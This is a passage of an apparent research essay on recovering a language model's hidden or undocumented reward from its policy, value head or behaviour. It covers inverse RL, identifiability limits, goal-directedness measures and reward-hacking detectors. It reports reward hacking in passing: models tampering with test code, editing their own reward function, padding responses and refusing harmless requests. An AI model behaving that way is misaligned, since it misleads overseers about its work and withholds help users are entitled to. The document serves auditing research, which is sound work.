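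r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) + γE[V(s') − Φ(s')] = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

The terms in Φ(s') cancel, so the equation holds. The policy depends only on differences between the Q-values in a state, so it doesn't change. Shaping the true reward with Φ = V turns it into Q − V, which is β log π.

Conversely, two rewards have the same soft-optimal policy only if they differ by potential shaping, a result that Kang traces to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work in economics. The two systems with undocumented payments are an example. A potential of −1 at B and zero elsewhere turns the bonus of 1 for moving right into the extra 1 for either action at B.

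The check therefore can't distinguish an error in the value head from potential shaping of the reward. If the value head is wrong by e(s) in each state, the implied reward changes by e(s) − γE[e(s')], which is itself potential shaping. If the head overstates B by 1 in the original task, the residual is −1 for moving right and 1 for each action at B. The residuals would be the same if the developer had actually subtracted 1 from the reward for moving right and added 1 to the reward for each action at B.

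With γ = 1 and a deterministic environment, errors in the value head cancel along any complete run, except for the error at the starting state, which is the same for all runs from that state. So if the residuals add up to different totals on different runs from the same state, errors in the value head cannot explain the difference, and the policy must differ from the optimum for the stated reward. But an examiner could have detected this difference without a value head, since V(S) is the same constant in all the totals. The value head adds information about where along a run the reward arrives, but its errors distort that information.

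### Choosing a reward is not identifying it

IQ-Learn still returns a single reward, and Kang examines what each part of its objective contributes. Adding a number c(s) to all the Q-values in each state s changes the first term (the average implied reward of the expert's actions) by (1 − γ)E[c(s₀)] and the starting-value term by −(1 − γ)E[c(s₀)]. The two terms sum to the average log-probability of the expert's actions, so together they measure only how well the policy fits those actions.

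Only the penalty determines which of the equally well-fitting rewards is chosen. Kang calls this "a penalty preference rather than statistical identification". In the two-step task, the choice depends on the form of the penalty. If each of the six actions counts once, the rewards with the smallest sum of squares are 1.08 and −0.92 at A. IQ-Learn averages the squares over the expert's data, which gives frequent actions more weight, and the rewards at A become 0.40 and −1.60. The true rewards at A are 2 and 0.

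LC-ERD's claim that softmax normalization singles out a unique smallest reward fails for the same reason, since the softmax itself discards the level of each state.

Once we fix how to measure size, there is a unique smallest reward, but it need not be the one that training used. In the example, the squares of the true rewards sum to 5, while the smallest possible sum is 2.58.

### Two discount factors or two environments

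One repair is to observe the same reward at work under two conditions. A discount factor changes how much the future counts and leaves immediate payments alone, so behaviour at two discount factors can separate them. Cao and colleagues write the implied-reward formula once for each of two agents, with policies π and π̃, soft values v and ṽ, and discount factors γ and γ̃. The reward is the same, so setting the two expressions equal removes it:

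β log(π(a|s)/π̃(a|s)) = γE[v(s')] − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s')] − v(s) + ṽ(s)

The left side comes from behaviour. With n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations in 2n unknown values. Cao and colleagues call the two problems value-distinguishing if, when the left side is set to zero, every solution has a constant v, a constant ṽ, or both. In that case the two policies determine the reward up to an added constant, and no value head is needed.

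The two systems with undocumented rewards behave identically at γ = 1, both moving right with probability 0.546. Suppose both developers retrain with γ = 0.5. The bonus for moving right keeps its full weight because it arrives immediately, while the extra reward at B comes one step later and counts for half. The system with the bonus now moves right with probability 0.644, and the system with the extra reward at B does so with probability 0.523.

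The two-step task is still not value-distinguishing. Every run has exactly one action at S and one at A or B, so adding 10 to all the rewards at A and B would leave both policies unchanged at either discount factor.

Checking the condition from its definition is hard. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent calculation. For each action a, it places the matrices I − γT_a and I − γ̃T̃_a side by side, where T_a and T̃_a hold the transition probabilities in the two environments. It then stacks these pairs into one large matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when that matrix has rank 2n − 1. If the two environments differ only in their discount factor, the condition requires only that different actions lead to sufficiently different places.

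This method can't identify some rewards, however many agents the examiner observes. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable if part of the state evolves regardless of everything else, as the weather or the stock market does in many models. A payment that depends only on the weather gives no one a reason to act differently. Likewise, a language model can't change its prompt, so a reward for being asked about chemistry would not affect any token it produces.

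The calculation can also be very sensitive to small imperfections in the policies. In the two-step task, the log-odds of moving left rather than right differ by (γ − γ̃)(V(A) − V(B)) between discount factors γ and γ̃. This difference is 0.407 for discount factors of 1 and 0.5, but only 0.008 for 1 and 0.99. Recovering V(A) − V(B) in the second case means dividing by 0.01, which multiplies any imperfection in the policies by 100. Cao and colleagues therefore advise checking how well conditioned the equations are, as well as whether they have a unique solution.

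The examiner must also know both discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows that with wrong discount factors, either no reward reproduces the observed policies or a unique one does, up to a constant, and it may be the wrong one. Suppose the developers trained the original two-step system with discount factors of 1 and 0.5, but the examiner believes they are 1 and 0.8. The examiner then calculates V(A) − V(B) = 2.03 instead of 0.81 and concludes that moving right earns 1.22 more than moving left, although the training reward included no such bonus. In the paper's experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors was compatible with any reward, so observing additional agents can expose a wrong guess.

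The method has a deeper problem for language models. Because text never returns to an earlier state, rewards can cancel at both discount factors. For example, with γ = 1 and γ̃ = 0.5, a reward function could give 0.5 for some chosen token, −1.5 for whatever token comes next and 1 for whatever comes after that. These rewards sum to 0 without discounting, and to 0.5 − 0.75 + 0.25 = 0 with it. A model trained at either discount factor would behave as though these rewards did not exist, provided its answers always continue for at least two tokens after the chosen one.

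Another practical obstacle is that the examiner needs a second training run that produces a model with the same objective. If the objective came from a term the developers added to the reward, they can add it again, but if it arose by accident in one run, the second model may not share it.

Cao and colleagues describe a related restriction that needs only one environment. If a task has a deadline and the reward for each action does not depend on the time, how the policy changes as the deadline approaches can identify the reward up to a constant. This requires actions that lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states, and a common number of steps after which every state is reachable. The restriction does not help with text, because a given prefix has a fixed length and so occurs at only one time.

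### One action with a known reward

Economists usually settle the matter with prior knowledge of a single action. In Rust's model of when to replace a bus engine, which Kang gives as the standard case, the cost of a new engine is part of the model and only the other rewards are unknown. Suppose that in every state there is one action, the anchor action a₀, that pays zero. Putting a reward of zero into the implied-reward formula gives

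V(s) = γE[V(s')] − β log π(a₀|s)

where the expectation is over the states that follow a₀. This equation contains no unknown reward. If γ is below 1 it has a unique solution, by the same shrinking-error argument as for the soft Bellman equation, and if every run ends we can solve it backwards.

In the two-step task, suppose the anchors are the worse action at A, the worse action at B and the left move at S. Then V(A) = −log 0.119 = 2.127, V(B) = −log 0.269 = 1.313 and V(S) = 2.127 − log 0.693 = 2.494. These are the correct soft values, computed from the policy alone.

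Van der Laan and colleagues extend this to any case where the mean reward in each state is known under some fixed way of choosing actions. They prove that for any policy exactly one reward satisfies such a condition, so the condition can never be disproved from the policy alone. An examiner who chooses the wrong condition will still get a complete set of rewards consistent with the behaviour.

A value head provides a second measurement of the same values. In the system that receives an extra 1 for either action at B, an examiner who believes that the worse action pays zero would calculate V(B) = 1.313, but the head would return 2.313. The disagreement means that the belief, the head or the assumption of soft optimality is wrong, and here it is the belief.

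### Stretches without reward

Many tasks give no reward for long stretches. A chess program, for example, may receive its reward only when the game ends. Knowing that every action in a region has zero reward restricts the reward much more than knowing the reward of one action per state.

The idea came up in a debate about coherence, the extent to which a system behaves as though it were pursuing some goal. Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, start from the objection that every policy is optimal for some reward, and respond by asking how many rewards a policy is optimal for. They define coherence as the chance of obtaining the policy by drawing a random reward and then choosing among that reward's optimal policies, divided by the chance of drawing the policy directly at random. Another version favours simple rewards by making most of the drawn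 rewards nonzero on only some transitions.

They trained classifiers to estimate this ratio in small deterministic environments with ten states and four actions. The best clue was how often a policy ended up staying in one state forever, which was less common among policies optimal for some reward. But in environments with random transitions, the optimal policies for different random rewards were spread almost evenly over all policies, so the measure could hardly distinguish goal-directed behaviour from random behaviour.

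A reader commenting on the post by Xu and colleagues proposed a more direct check. If a goal lies far in the future, its value function should satisfy the Bellman equation with no reward at the current step. A co-author replied that every policy has some value function consistent with both it and the Bellman equation. The reader answered that this holds only if the equation allows a reward at every step, and gave a counterexample.

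Consider two states, X and Y, in which a system can stay or move to the other. It always moves from X to Y, which implies that Y is worth more than X, and always moves from Y to X, which implies the opposite. Without rewards along the way, no values can explain both choices unless the system is indifferent between the two states.

Entropy regularization turns this into a numerical test. In a region without reward, β log π(a|s) = γE[V(s')] − V(s), so the log-odds of ending up in Y rather than X are γ(V(Y) − V(X))/β, wherever the system makes the choice. A policy that switches between X and Y with probability 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1 in favour of Y when it is in X, and 1 to 9 when it is in Y. No value function can produce both. Equal values for X and Y don't explain the policy either, because a soft optimizer would then choose each half the time.

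Later in 2024, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* by johnswentworth turned the argument into a proof for ordinary, unregularized policies. The proof covers deterministic environments where the run stops at a fixed time and only the final state has value. Some policies are then optimal only if all final states have equal value. One example is a policy that never leaves its current state although it could reach any other. For this policy to be optimal from every starting state, each state must be at least as good as every other, so all their values must be equal.

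The general proof works backwards from the final values. If a policy can reach either of two states and sometimes picks one and sometimes the other, the best final values attainable from the two must be equal. When chains of these equalities connect all the final states, every final state must have the same value. For a policy that is only close to optimal, the equalities become limits on how much the values can differ.

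The theorem assumes there are no intermediate rewards, since a large enough reward at each step could justify any choice. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* compares this to electric fields. Any field can arise from some arrangement of charges, but only certain fields are possible in a region without charges. The proof also breaks down when the system has to act while uncertain about its current state.

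### What the restriction means for text

X and Y contradict each other because the system can reach the same state in more than one way. This can't happen in a language model that only writes text, because only one sequence of steps leads to each text.

Suppose the model receives no reward before its last token, and γ = 1. With a reference model, the zero-reward equation for a token that turns s into s' is

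V(s') − V(s) = β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))

The value of the prompt can be any number. Given that number, the equation determines the value of every one-token continuation, then every two-token continuation, and so on. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each text, so these values can't conflict. After t tokens, the value equals the prompt's value plus β times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for those t tokens.

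These values also satisfy the soft Bellman equation. Substituting them into β log Σ π_ref exp(V(s')/β) turns each term into π(a|s) exp(V(s)/β). The probabilities sum to 1, so the result is V(s). Every policy with full support therefore passes, including one produced by adding random noise to the reference model's logits. The restriction rules out no policies here, although it rules out many in a small world with loops.

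The consistency test would provide some evidence if the reward depended on less than the full text. When a model plays chess in writing, for example, different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. If only the position matters for what follows, the values after both sequences should be equal, and the model's log-ratios can contradict that. But the examiner has to know which differences between texts don't affect the reward.

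The other way to make the restriction testable is to measure V independently. A value head trained on observed rewards estimates a value for each prefix, and these estimates need not agree with the policy's log-ratios. The equation then gives a separate prediction for every token before the last. Adding the same constant to all the values for one prompt doesn't change these predictions, so the head only has to be right about how the value changes as the answer grows.

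The two-step task with a 50:50 reference policy can represent a two-token answer. Choosing L as the first token raises the value from 1.108 to 1.434, and this increase of 0.326 equals the log-ratio, log(0.693/0.5). Suppose training also adds a hidden bonus of 1 for the token R. The soft value of the prompt becomes 1.531, while V(B) remains 0.620, so choosing R lowers the value by 0.911. But the model is slightly more likely to choose R than the reference is, with a log-ratio of 0.089. The difference between 0.089 and −0.911 is 1, the size of the hidden bonus.

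The equation also holds over longer sequences of tokens, which makes small rewards easier to detect. Over 100 tokens, the left side becomes the difference between the last value and the first, and the right side becomes the sum of 100 log-ratios. A hidden reward of 0.01 per token adds up to 1, while errors in the value head enter only at the two ends. In a token-by-token comparison, the error in each estimate could obscure a reward of 0.01.

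The test does not reveal a hidden term in the final score. Such a term raises the value of the prefixes that lead to it, and a soft-optimal policy shifts its probabilities to match, so every equation before the last token still holds. In the two-step task, the system with the extra reward at B passes at the first token. The discrepancy appears only at the last token, where the examiner has to compare the implied reward with the score the developers say they gave.

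### Models trained on the residual itself

Some training methods, such as Path Consistency Learning, reduce this residual directly. More recently, Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization (TBRM) and VIMPO have applied similar residuals to language models. If training succeeds, the policy and the value function agree under the training reward by construction, so their agreement shows only that the optimization worked.

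How much an examiner can still learn depends on where the value function comes from. Suppose a separate value network was trained together with the policy, and the training reward included an undisclosed bonus for certain tokens. The residual is near zero when computed with the bonus, but an examiner who assumes those tokens earn no reward will get a nonzero residual there, which reveals the bonus. If the values were instead computed from the policy's own log-ratios, the zero-reward equation always holds because its two sides are the same quantity. A bonus for a token would be absorbed into the values of the texts that follow, so no token before the last could reveal it.

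The equation also needs a correction when "value" means expected reward alone. In a stretch without reward, the plain value stays the same on average from one token to the next. The average of β log(π/π_ref) under the policy is not zero, since it equals β times the KL divergence at that point. A residual written for plain value therefore includes an extra divergence term:

U(s') − U(s) ≈ β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) − β KL(s)

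Here U is the plain value and KL(s) is the divergence between the model's next-token distribution and the reference model's. The relation is exact if the divergence at later tokens is the same whichever token the model picks now. At the start of the two-token answer, the correction is 0.076. Without it, an examiner with a perfectly accurate plain value head would find a positive average residual wherever training has moved the model away from its reference. The examiner could then mistake the ordinary effect of training for a hidden reward.

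## The case for inferring the objective from behaviour alone

Errors in a value head carry over into the implied reward, and a model trained with GRPO has no value head. Some researchers therefore infer the objective from the system's outputs instead, comparing them either with those of an earlier version or with the outputs expected under a proposed goal.

This can work because, as the two-step task showed, we can calculate the differences between the total rewards of complete paths from the probabilities of those paths, without knowing the value of any state in between.

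### The reward of a whole response

For a language model, we can treat the complete response y to a prompt x as a single action. Nothing follows it, so the soft Bellman equations reduce to

R(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + V(x)

The soft value of the prompt, V(x), is the same for every response to that prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses. The table applies the formula to the two-step task with β = 1 and a 50:50 reference policy, which gives every path probability 0.25. V(S) is then 1.108.

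| Path | Probability | Log-ratio | Log-ratio + V(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, then better | 0.610 | 0.892 | 2 |
| R, then better | 0.225 | −0.108 | 1 |
| L, then worse | 0.083 | −1.108 | 0 |
| R, then worse | 0.083 | −1.108 | 0 |

The log-ratios alone give the differences between the totals. An examiner with both models' token probabilities can calculate the log-ratio of any response exactly by summing the log-ratios of its tokens, but one who sees only the models' written output has to estimate it.

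In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to recover a reward from written output. They trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text. They then fitted a reward to pairs of outputs, each matching a non-toxic text from the trained model with a toxic one from the original. The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. But choosing such pairs requires knowing that the training was about toxicity, which is the kind of thing an examiner would want to find out.

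### Picking out the trained model's response

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a reward from samples of the trained model and the baseline model it was trained from, without needing to sort the outputs first. It does not use a value head, training logs or the original reward model.

Fitting the formula for R directly would require V(x), which involves a sum over every possible response. Beigi and colleagues avoid the sum by turning the problem into a classification task. For each prompt they collect one response from the trained model and K responses from the baseline, and they train a network to pick out the trained model's response. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is response i is proportional to

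π(y_i|x) × Π_{j≠i} π_ref(y_j|x)

The soft-optimal policy makes π(y_i|x) equal to π_ref(y_i|x) exp((R(x,y_i) − V(x))/β). After this substitution, every candidate has the same product of baseline probabilities and the same factor exp(−V(x)/β). Both cancel, which leaves

P(i) = exp(R(x,y_i)/β) / Σ exp(R(x,y_j)/β)

In the two-step task with K = 4, suppose the candidates are the path worth 2, the path worth 1 and three paths worth nothing. The probability that the trained system produced the path worth 2 is e²/(e² + e + 3) = 0.564. A network that predicts these probabilities correctly for every set of candidates has learned all the differences between total rewards, in units of β. Beigi and colleagues prove that only an added constant for each prompt remains undetermined, provided the reward is assigned to the whole response.

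Beigi and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B, an open-weight language model, using five existing reward models so that they could compare each reconstruction with the original. The standard setting used K = 4, 50,000 pairs of responses and a reward network with 98 million parameters. The Spearman rank correlation between the original and reconstructed rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, and they agreed on which of two responses was better in 84% to 88% of cases. Beigi and colleagues claim in their introduction that the correlation was at least 0.89 in every configuration, but their table shows 0.89 for only one of the five reward models.

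The amount of data made a large difference. Cutting it from 50,000 pairs to 5,000 lowered the correlation from 0.89 to 0.79. Raising K from 4 to 16 brought the correlation only to 0.90 and made training take almost four times as long.

Even a highly correlated reward could contain errors that matter once a model optimizes it, so Beigi and colleagues trained new models on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the new models' responses to those of the original trained models in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. In one comparison of methods, the average score under the known reward was 2.15 for the baseline, 4.41 for the new model and 4.55 for the original trained model. But the KL divergence from the original trained model fell only from 0.046 to 0.024, so the new model matched the original's scores much more closely than its probabilities. A reward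 term that affected only a few responses could be missing from the reconstruction without changing these averages much.

A single reconstructed reward also does not show how many others would have fitted the data. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) instead estimate a probability distribution over rewards. They too treat a complete response as one action, and they assume that its reward is a weighted sum of features from a fixed text encoder. They start with a broad distribution over the weights and update it with successive batches of response pairs from the trained and baseline models. The distribution narrows when the data rule out rewards, and it may widen because the batches conflict or because the assumed form of the reward is wrong.

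The distribution also indicates which prompts to distrust. Where plausible rewards score a response very differently, the examiner shouldn't rely on their average. Bou and colleagues test the estimate by inserting irrelevant keywords, which should make a sound estimate less certain but may make one that relies on a shortcut more certain. But the distribution covers only weighted sums of the chosen features, so it can narrow around a wrong answer if the true reward has another form.

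### From a reward to a hacking score

A reward network outputs one number per response, which doesn't show what earned the reward. Beigi and colleagues break the number down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They apply it to the last layer before the reward output. Since the output is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, the reward becomes a sum over features:

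R ≈ Σ ω_i f_i + c

Here f_i is how strongly feature i is active, ω_i is how much reward each unit of that activation adds, and c is a constant. The autoencoder's training loss penalizes errors in the reconstructed activations, with an extra penalty for errors that change the reward. To find out what a feature represents, Beigi and colleagues collect the texts that activate it most and have GPT-4o summarize what those texts have in common.

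The next step needs a set of responses already labelled as reward hacking. For each feature, the method calculates its average contribution to the reward on these responses, subtracts its average contribution on ordinary responses, and divides by the standard deviation of its contribution on ordinary responses. It flags a feature if the result exceeds 2 and the feature raises the reward of the hacked responses. Without the comparison to ordinary responses, the method could flag a feature, such as one for helpfulness, that may contribute a lot to all responses. The hacking score of a new response is the size of the total contribution from the flagged features.

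Beigi and colleagues compared this score with two simpler detectors: the reward that the hack exploits, and a rule specific to each kind of hack, such as response length. They measured each detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random hacked response above a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Kind of hack | Exploited reward | Specific rule | Feature score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimizing a synthetic reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
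| Padding responses | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

For padded responses, the method flagged 22 features: eight for verbose elaboration, six for restatement, five for unnecessary caveats and three for padding with lists. Beigi and colleagues also retrained the models with a penalty on flagged features. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. These changes are better evidence than the detection scores that the features help to produce the behaviour rather than merely accompany it.

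The labelled examples supply the information about what to look for, although Beigi and colleagues write that the method finds these patterns without being told. They acknowledge that it needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples and that this limits its use against unexpected hacks. Reconstructing the reward requires no such labels, so an examiner could still look through the features for anything suspicious. The experiments do not measure how often that would succeed.

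### How well a proposed goal predicts behaviour

An examiner can also start from a goal and ask how well it explains the system's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), uses a soft-optimal policy to make the prediction.

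Let U be a proposed utility function, which plays the part of the reward, and let π_β be the soft-optimal policy for U at temperature β. With n actions available at each step,

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(a|s) − log(1/n) ) ]

The expectation is over the system's actual behaviour, and the sum is over its decisions. The score is therefore the improvement in log-probability over a prediction that all actions are equally likely. MacDermott and colleagues write the formula with a "rationality parameter" that multiplies the utility and corresponds to 1/β here. Because this parameter can vary, a clumsy system can still count as pursuing a goal.

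In their main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. A soft-optimal policy moves towards the cheese with odds of exp(2/β), which match the mouse's odds of 4 to 1 when 1/β = log 2. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves under this policy is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss would give log 0.5 = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19.

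For a mouse that always moves towards the cheese, the prediction keeps improving as the temperature β approaches zero. The log-probability approaches 0 and the score approaches 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the definition allows negative temperatures. Doubling the utility leaves every score unchanged, since the best β also doubles.

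The same calculation can reveal an undocumented reward. In the two-step system with a bonus of 1 for moving right, the stated reward scores 0.14. Adding the bonus raises the score to 0.21, so the stated reward leaves out something that affects behaviour. An examiner could discover this without a value head, but would first have to think of the right bonus to test.

### Searching for an unknown goal

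MacDermott and colleagues therefore extend the measure to a class of utility functions and take the best score in the class. They mention a content recommender that someone suspects of influencing its users' preferences, without knowing in which direction. A neural network can represent the utility, and training adjusts its parameters and the temperature together to predict the behaviour better. Training can miss the best utility, so the resulting score is only a lower bound on the best score in the class.

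The class of utility functions must not be too broad. If utility can depend directly on actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function favours exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility only over chosen outcomes, and they warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would tell us little. Reconstructing rewards from text has the same weakness, because a network trained to distinguish two models will learn a reward that reflects any systematic difference between them, even a difference that serves no goal.

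One test of the measure used a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent had to reach a target square without falling off a cliff, while a wind sometimes pushed it towards the edge. With respect to the environment's own reward, an optimal policy scored 37.8, but one that took random actions 10% of the time scored 2.4. The second policy scored 26.1 with respect to a utility fitted by a neural network. One likely reason for the gap is that a soft optimizer makes dangerous mistakes less often than harmless ones, while the second policy made its random moves without regard to danger.

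In a second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to four and measured the optimal policy each time. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The score for the fitted utility stayed between 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so a utility that valued only those squares predicted its moves better than the true reward did. An examiner who relied on the best fit would have inferred a narrower goal than the one the policy was optimizing. With one target square, the fitted utility scored 34.3, below the true reward's 37.8, which suggests that the search missed higher-scoring utilities.

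Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. They ask whether a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese or simply relief from hunger, and doubt that anyone can tell without first defining the goal precisely. They also consider a maze with no cheese, where the MEG score is zero for all behaviour and so cannot distinguish a mouse that doesn't want cheese from one that does but has none to find. And if a second mouse reacts to the first, predicting either requires a model of how each reasons about the other, which quickly becomes too complex to compute.

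MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the evidence that behaviour provides, and in an empty maze there is none, so the zero score is a weaker objection than it looks. The question of which goal the mouse has is harder to dismiss. More varied tests can separate goals that would lead to different behaviour in those tests, but the examiner may care about situations that no test has covered. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well anyone can predict an agent in a new environment from behavioural data alone, assuming that an internal model of the world guides the agent's behaviour.

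Behaviour also depends on both what a system is trying to do and what it is able to do. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes drawn in text. When the agent needed a key to open a door, it always succeeded. In another version there was no door, so the key was useless, yet the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the agent's mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and only one contained a useless key, the agent collected the key in 67% of runs.

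Without access to a value head, these tests detected an attraction to the key that the task did not require. They cannot determine whether the key was itself part of the model's objective or the model wrongly predicted that it would need the key.

Arghal and colleagues also had a practical problem with action probabilities. The model reasons in writing before each move, and by the end of the reasoning the probability of the chosen move is close to 1. They therefore estimated its policy by counting its moves over repeated runs. Computing the implied reward from the final move alone would miss the point where the model made its choice.

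### Predicting goals from the training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict a system's goals before observing its behaviour in new situations. They trained agents in a maze to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, then trained some of them again with a different object. They tested each agent in 276 environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first across 100 runs. The main analysis used 108 agents with different training histories. All of them had a value head from PPO training, but the analysis uses only their choices.

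The agents had largely consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, although nothing in training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score so that the log-odds of choosing one object over another are proportional to the difference in their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This supports the behavioural view because a short list of values can summarize many choices, including ones the examiner has not seen.

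To predict these values from the training history, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It represents an agent by ten numbers instead of its 4.8 million parameters, and derives from them a value for each colour and shape. The value v of an object is the sum of the values of its features. The modelled probability of reaching the object rather than nothing is p = e^v/(1 + e^v), and simulated training changes the ten numbers to increase

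p + τ h(p)

where h(p) is the entropy of the choice and τ its weight. The maximum is at v = 1/τ. These are the log-odds of a soft-optimal choice between rewards of 1 and 0 with β = τ.

A simplified case, in which all features are equally easy to learn and start at zero, shows how training history matters. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 0.5 each, in units of 1/τ. If the second stage uses a black cross, the cross shape already provides half of the required value, so black and cross share the missing half equally, leaving red at 0.5, cross at 0.75 and black at 0.25. Training on the black cross alone would have given black and cross 0.5 each. The old value of red therefore persists, the repeated feature becomes stronger, and the new feature gains less. Brown and Young observed all three effects in the real agents. Their full model also allows some features to be easier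 to learn than others, and with it they found that shapes were more influential than colours.

They fitted one set of 57 constants to an expanded dataset of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The model predicted which object an agent would prefer in 87.7% of clear cases, or 79.0% when they excluded the probability of reaching neither object from the calculation. Its average prediction error (KL divergence) was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for uniform guessing. The error was 0.153 on agents left out of the fitting. The evidence comes from one network design in simple mazes, with one training run for each history.

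An examiner looking for a hidden objective could compare the preferences predicted from a system's documented training with the preferences it has. Omitting part of the training history does make the predictions worse, since the model's error rose from 0.151 to 0.204 when it used only the last stage. But these errors are averages over many agents. For a single agent, the effect of an undocumented training stage would be hard to distinguish from the model's ordinary errors.

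### What whole-response reward cannot place

Behavioural methods cannot identify where the reward occurs. They cannot distinguish the bonus for moving right from the extra reward at B, whereas an accurate value head can. A classifier trained on complete paths would recover the same four totals for both systems, and both rewards get a MEG score of 0.21.

MacDermott and colleagues prove a related result. If a system can affect a target only through some intermediate outcome, and that outcome contains everything about the system's decisions that matters for the target, the system's score for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as its score for the target. A system that pursues an outcome due next week will therefore look at least as strongly directed at the state of the world tomorrow. This helps an examiner who cannot wait a week, but it does not show which of the two the system was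 rewarded for.

Defenders of the behavioural approach can reply that it often doesn't matter at which step a reward arrives. Many language models receive a single reward at the end of a response, so the total fully specifies the reward. When rewards arrive at several steps, potential shaping can move them between steps without changing the policy in the current environment.

The reply is weaker for agents that act over many steps. Suppose a coding agent often opens the test file before submitting a program that passes the tests. Developers may be able to tell from the totals that such runs earn more, but not whether the extra reward came from opening the file or from passing the tests. If they later give the agent another way to pass the tests and train it further on the same reward, its behaviour will depend on which of the two was rewarded.

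## The case that trained policies are not soft optimizers

Both the implied reward and the behavioural methods model the system as a soft optimizer of some reward. Sceptics raise two objections to this assumption. The stronger objection is that a network trained with reward need not pursue reward, or anything like it. The weaker one is that, even if the network pursues a goal, its probabilities differ from the soft optimum for ordinary reasons, and an examiner could mistake the differences for evidence of hidden rewards.

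### Reward as a cause of habits

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes the stronger objection about policy-gradient methods such as PPO. In these methods, reward determines how strongly each update reinforces what the network just did. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that led it to do so, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. None of these computations has to refer to reward. Some theorems guarantee that training ends in an optimal policy, but they assume the system tries every action, which Turner says no real agent does.

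In the two-step task, a network could arrive at the right probabilities by learning tendencies to go left and to choose the better action at A. The reward implied by those probabilities would be 2 even if nothing inside the network represented that reward.

Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for a system that would reliably choose reward over completing the task if it could have only one. A follow-up, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, argues that language models rarely fit this description and that what people call reward hacking is mostly finding unintended solutions, such as writing the expected test results into a program. In an Anthropic experiment, a model that could modify its own reward function did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But Turner withdraws one of the 2022 arguments because language models have read about reward before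 reinforcement learning starts, so training could strengthen reasoning about reward that is already there. One commenter adds that models such as OpenAI's o3 sometimes do things that training never explicitly rewarded, including tampering with test code, if that makes the task count as solved.

Others reject the argument more broadly. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern considers reward the target of many kinds of reinforcement learning algorithms, and it asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the training process that shapes a system from the system's own choice of actions, which is all that remains once training stops.

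An undocumented reward bonus would affect the value head even if the policy were only a set of habits. Turner's argument therefore doesn't stop the examiner from discovering what training rewarded, but it does undermine the further inference that the system is trying to obtain it.

The usual reply is that a reward that predicts behaviour in new situations is useful whatever mechanism produces the behaviour. Brown and Young's maze agents support this, since scores fitted to some pairs of objects predicted most of the agents' other choices. But the prediction has to succeed in situations that differ from training. Suppose a sign at S shows the payments, and the payment shown for B changes to 3. A system that pursues the payments will favour right, while one with a habit of going left will still favour left, although the two behaved identically in training. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge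 that their measure only scores predictions in the situations where the system was observed. They suggest that intervening on the environment might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the observed behaviour.

### How ordinary training bends the residual

The weaker objection calls for some arithmetic. Suppose the value head is exactly right about the policy as it stands, so that V is that policy's own expected reward plus β times its expected entropy. In each state,

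V(s) = Σ π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − β log π(a|s)]

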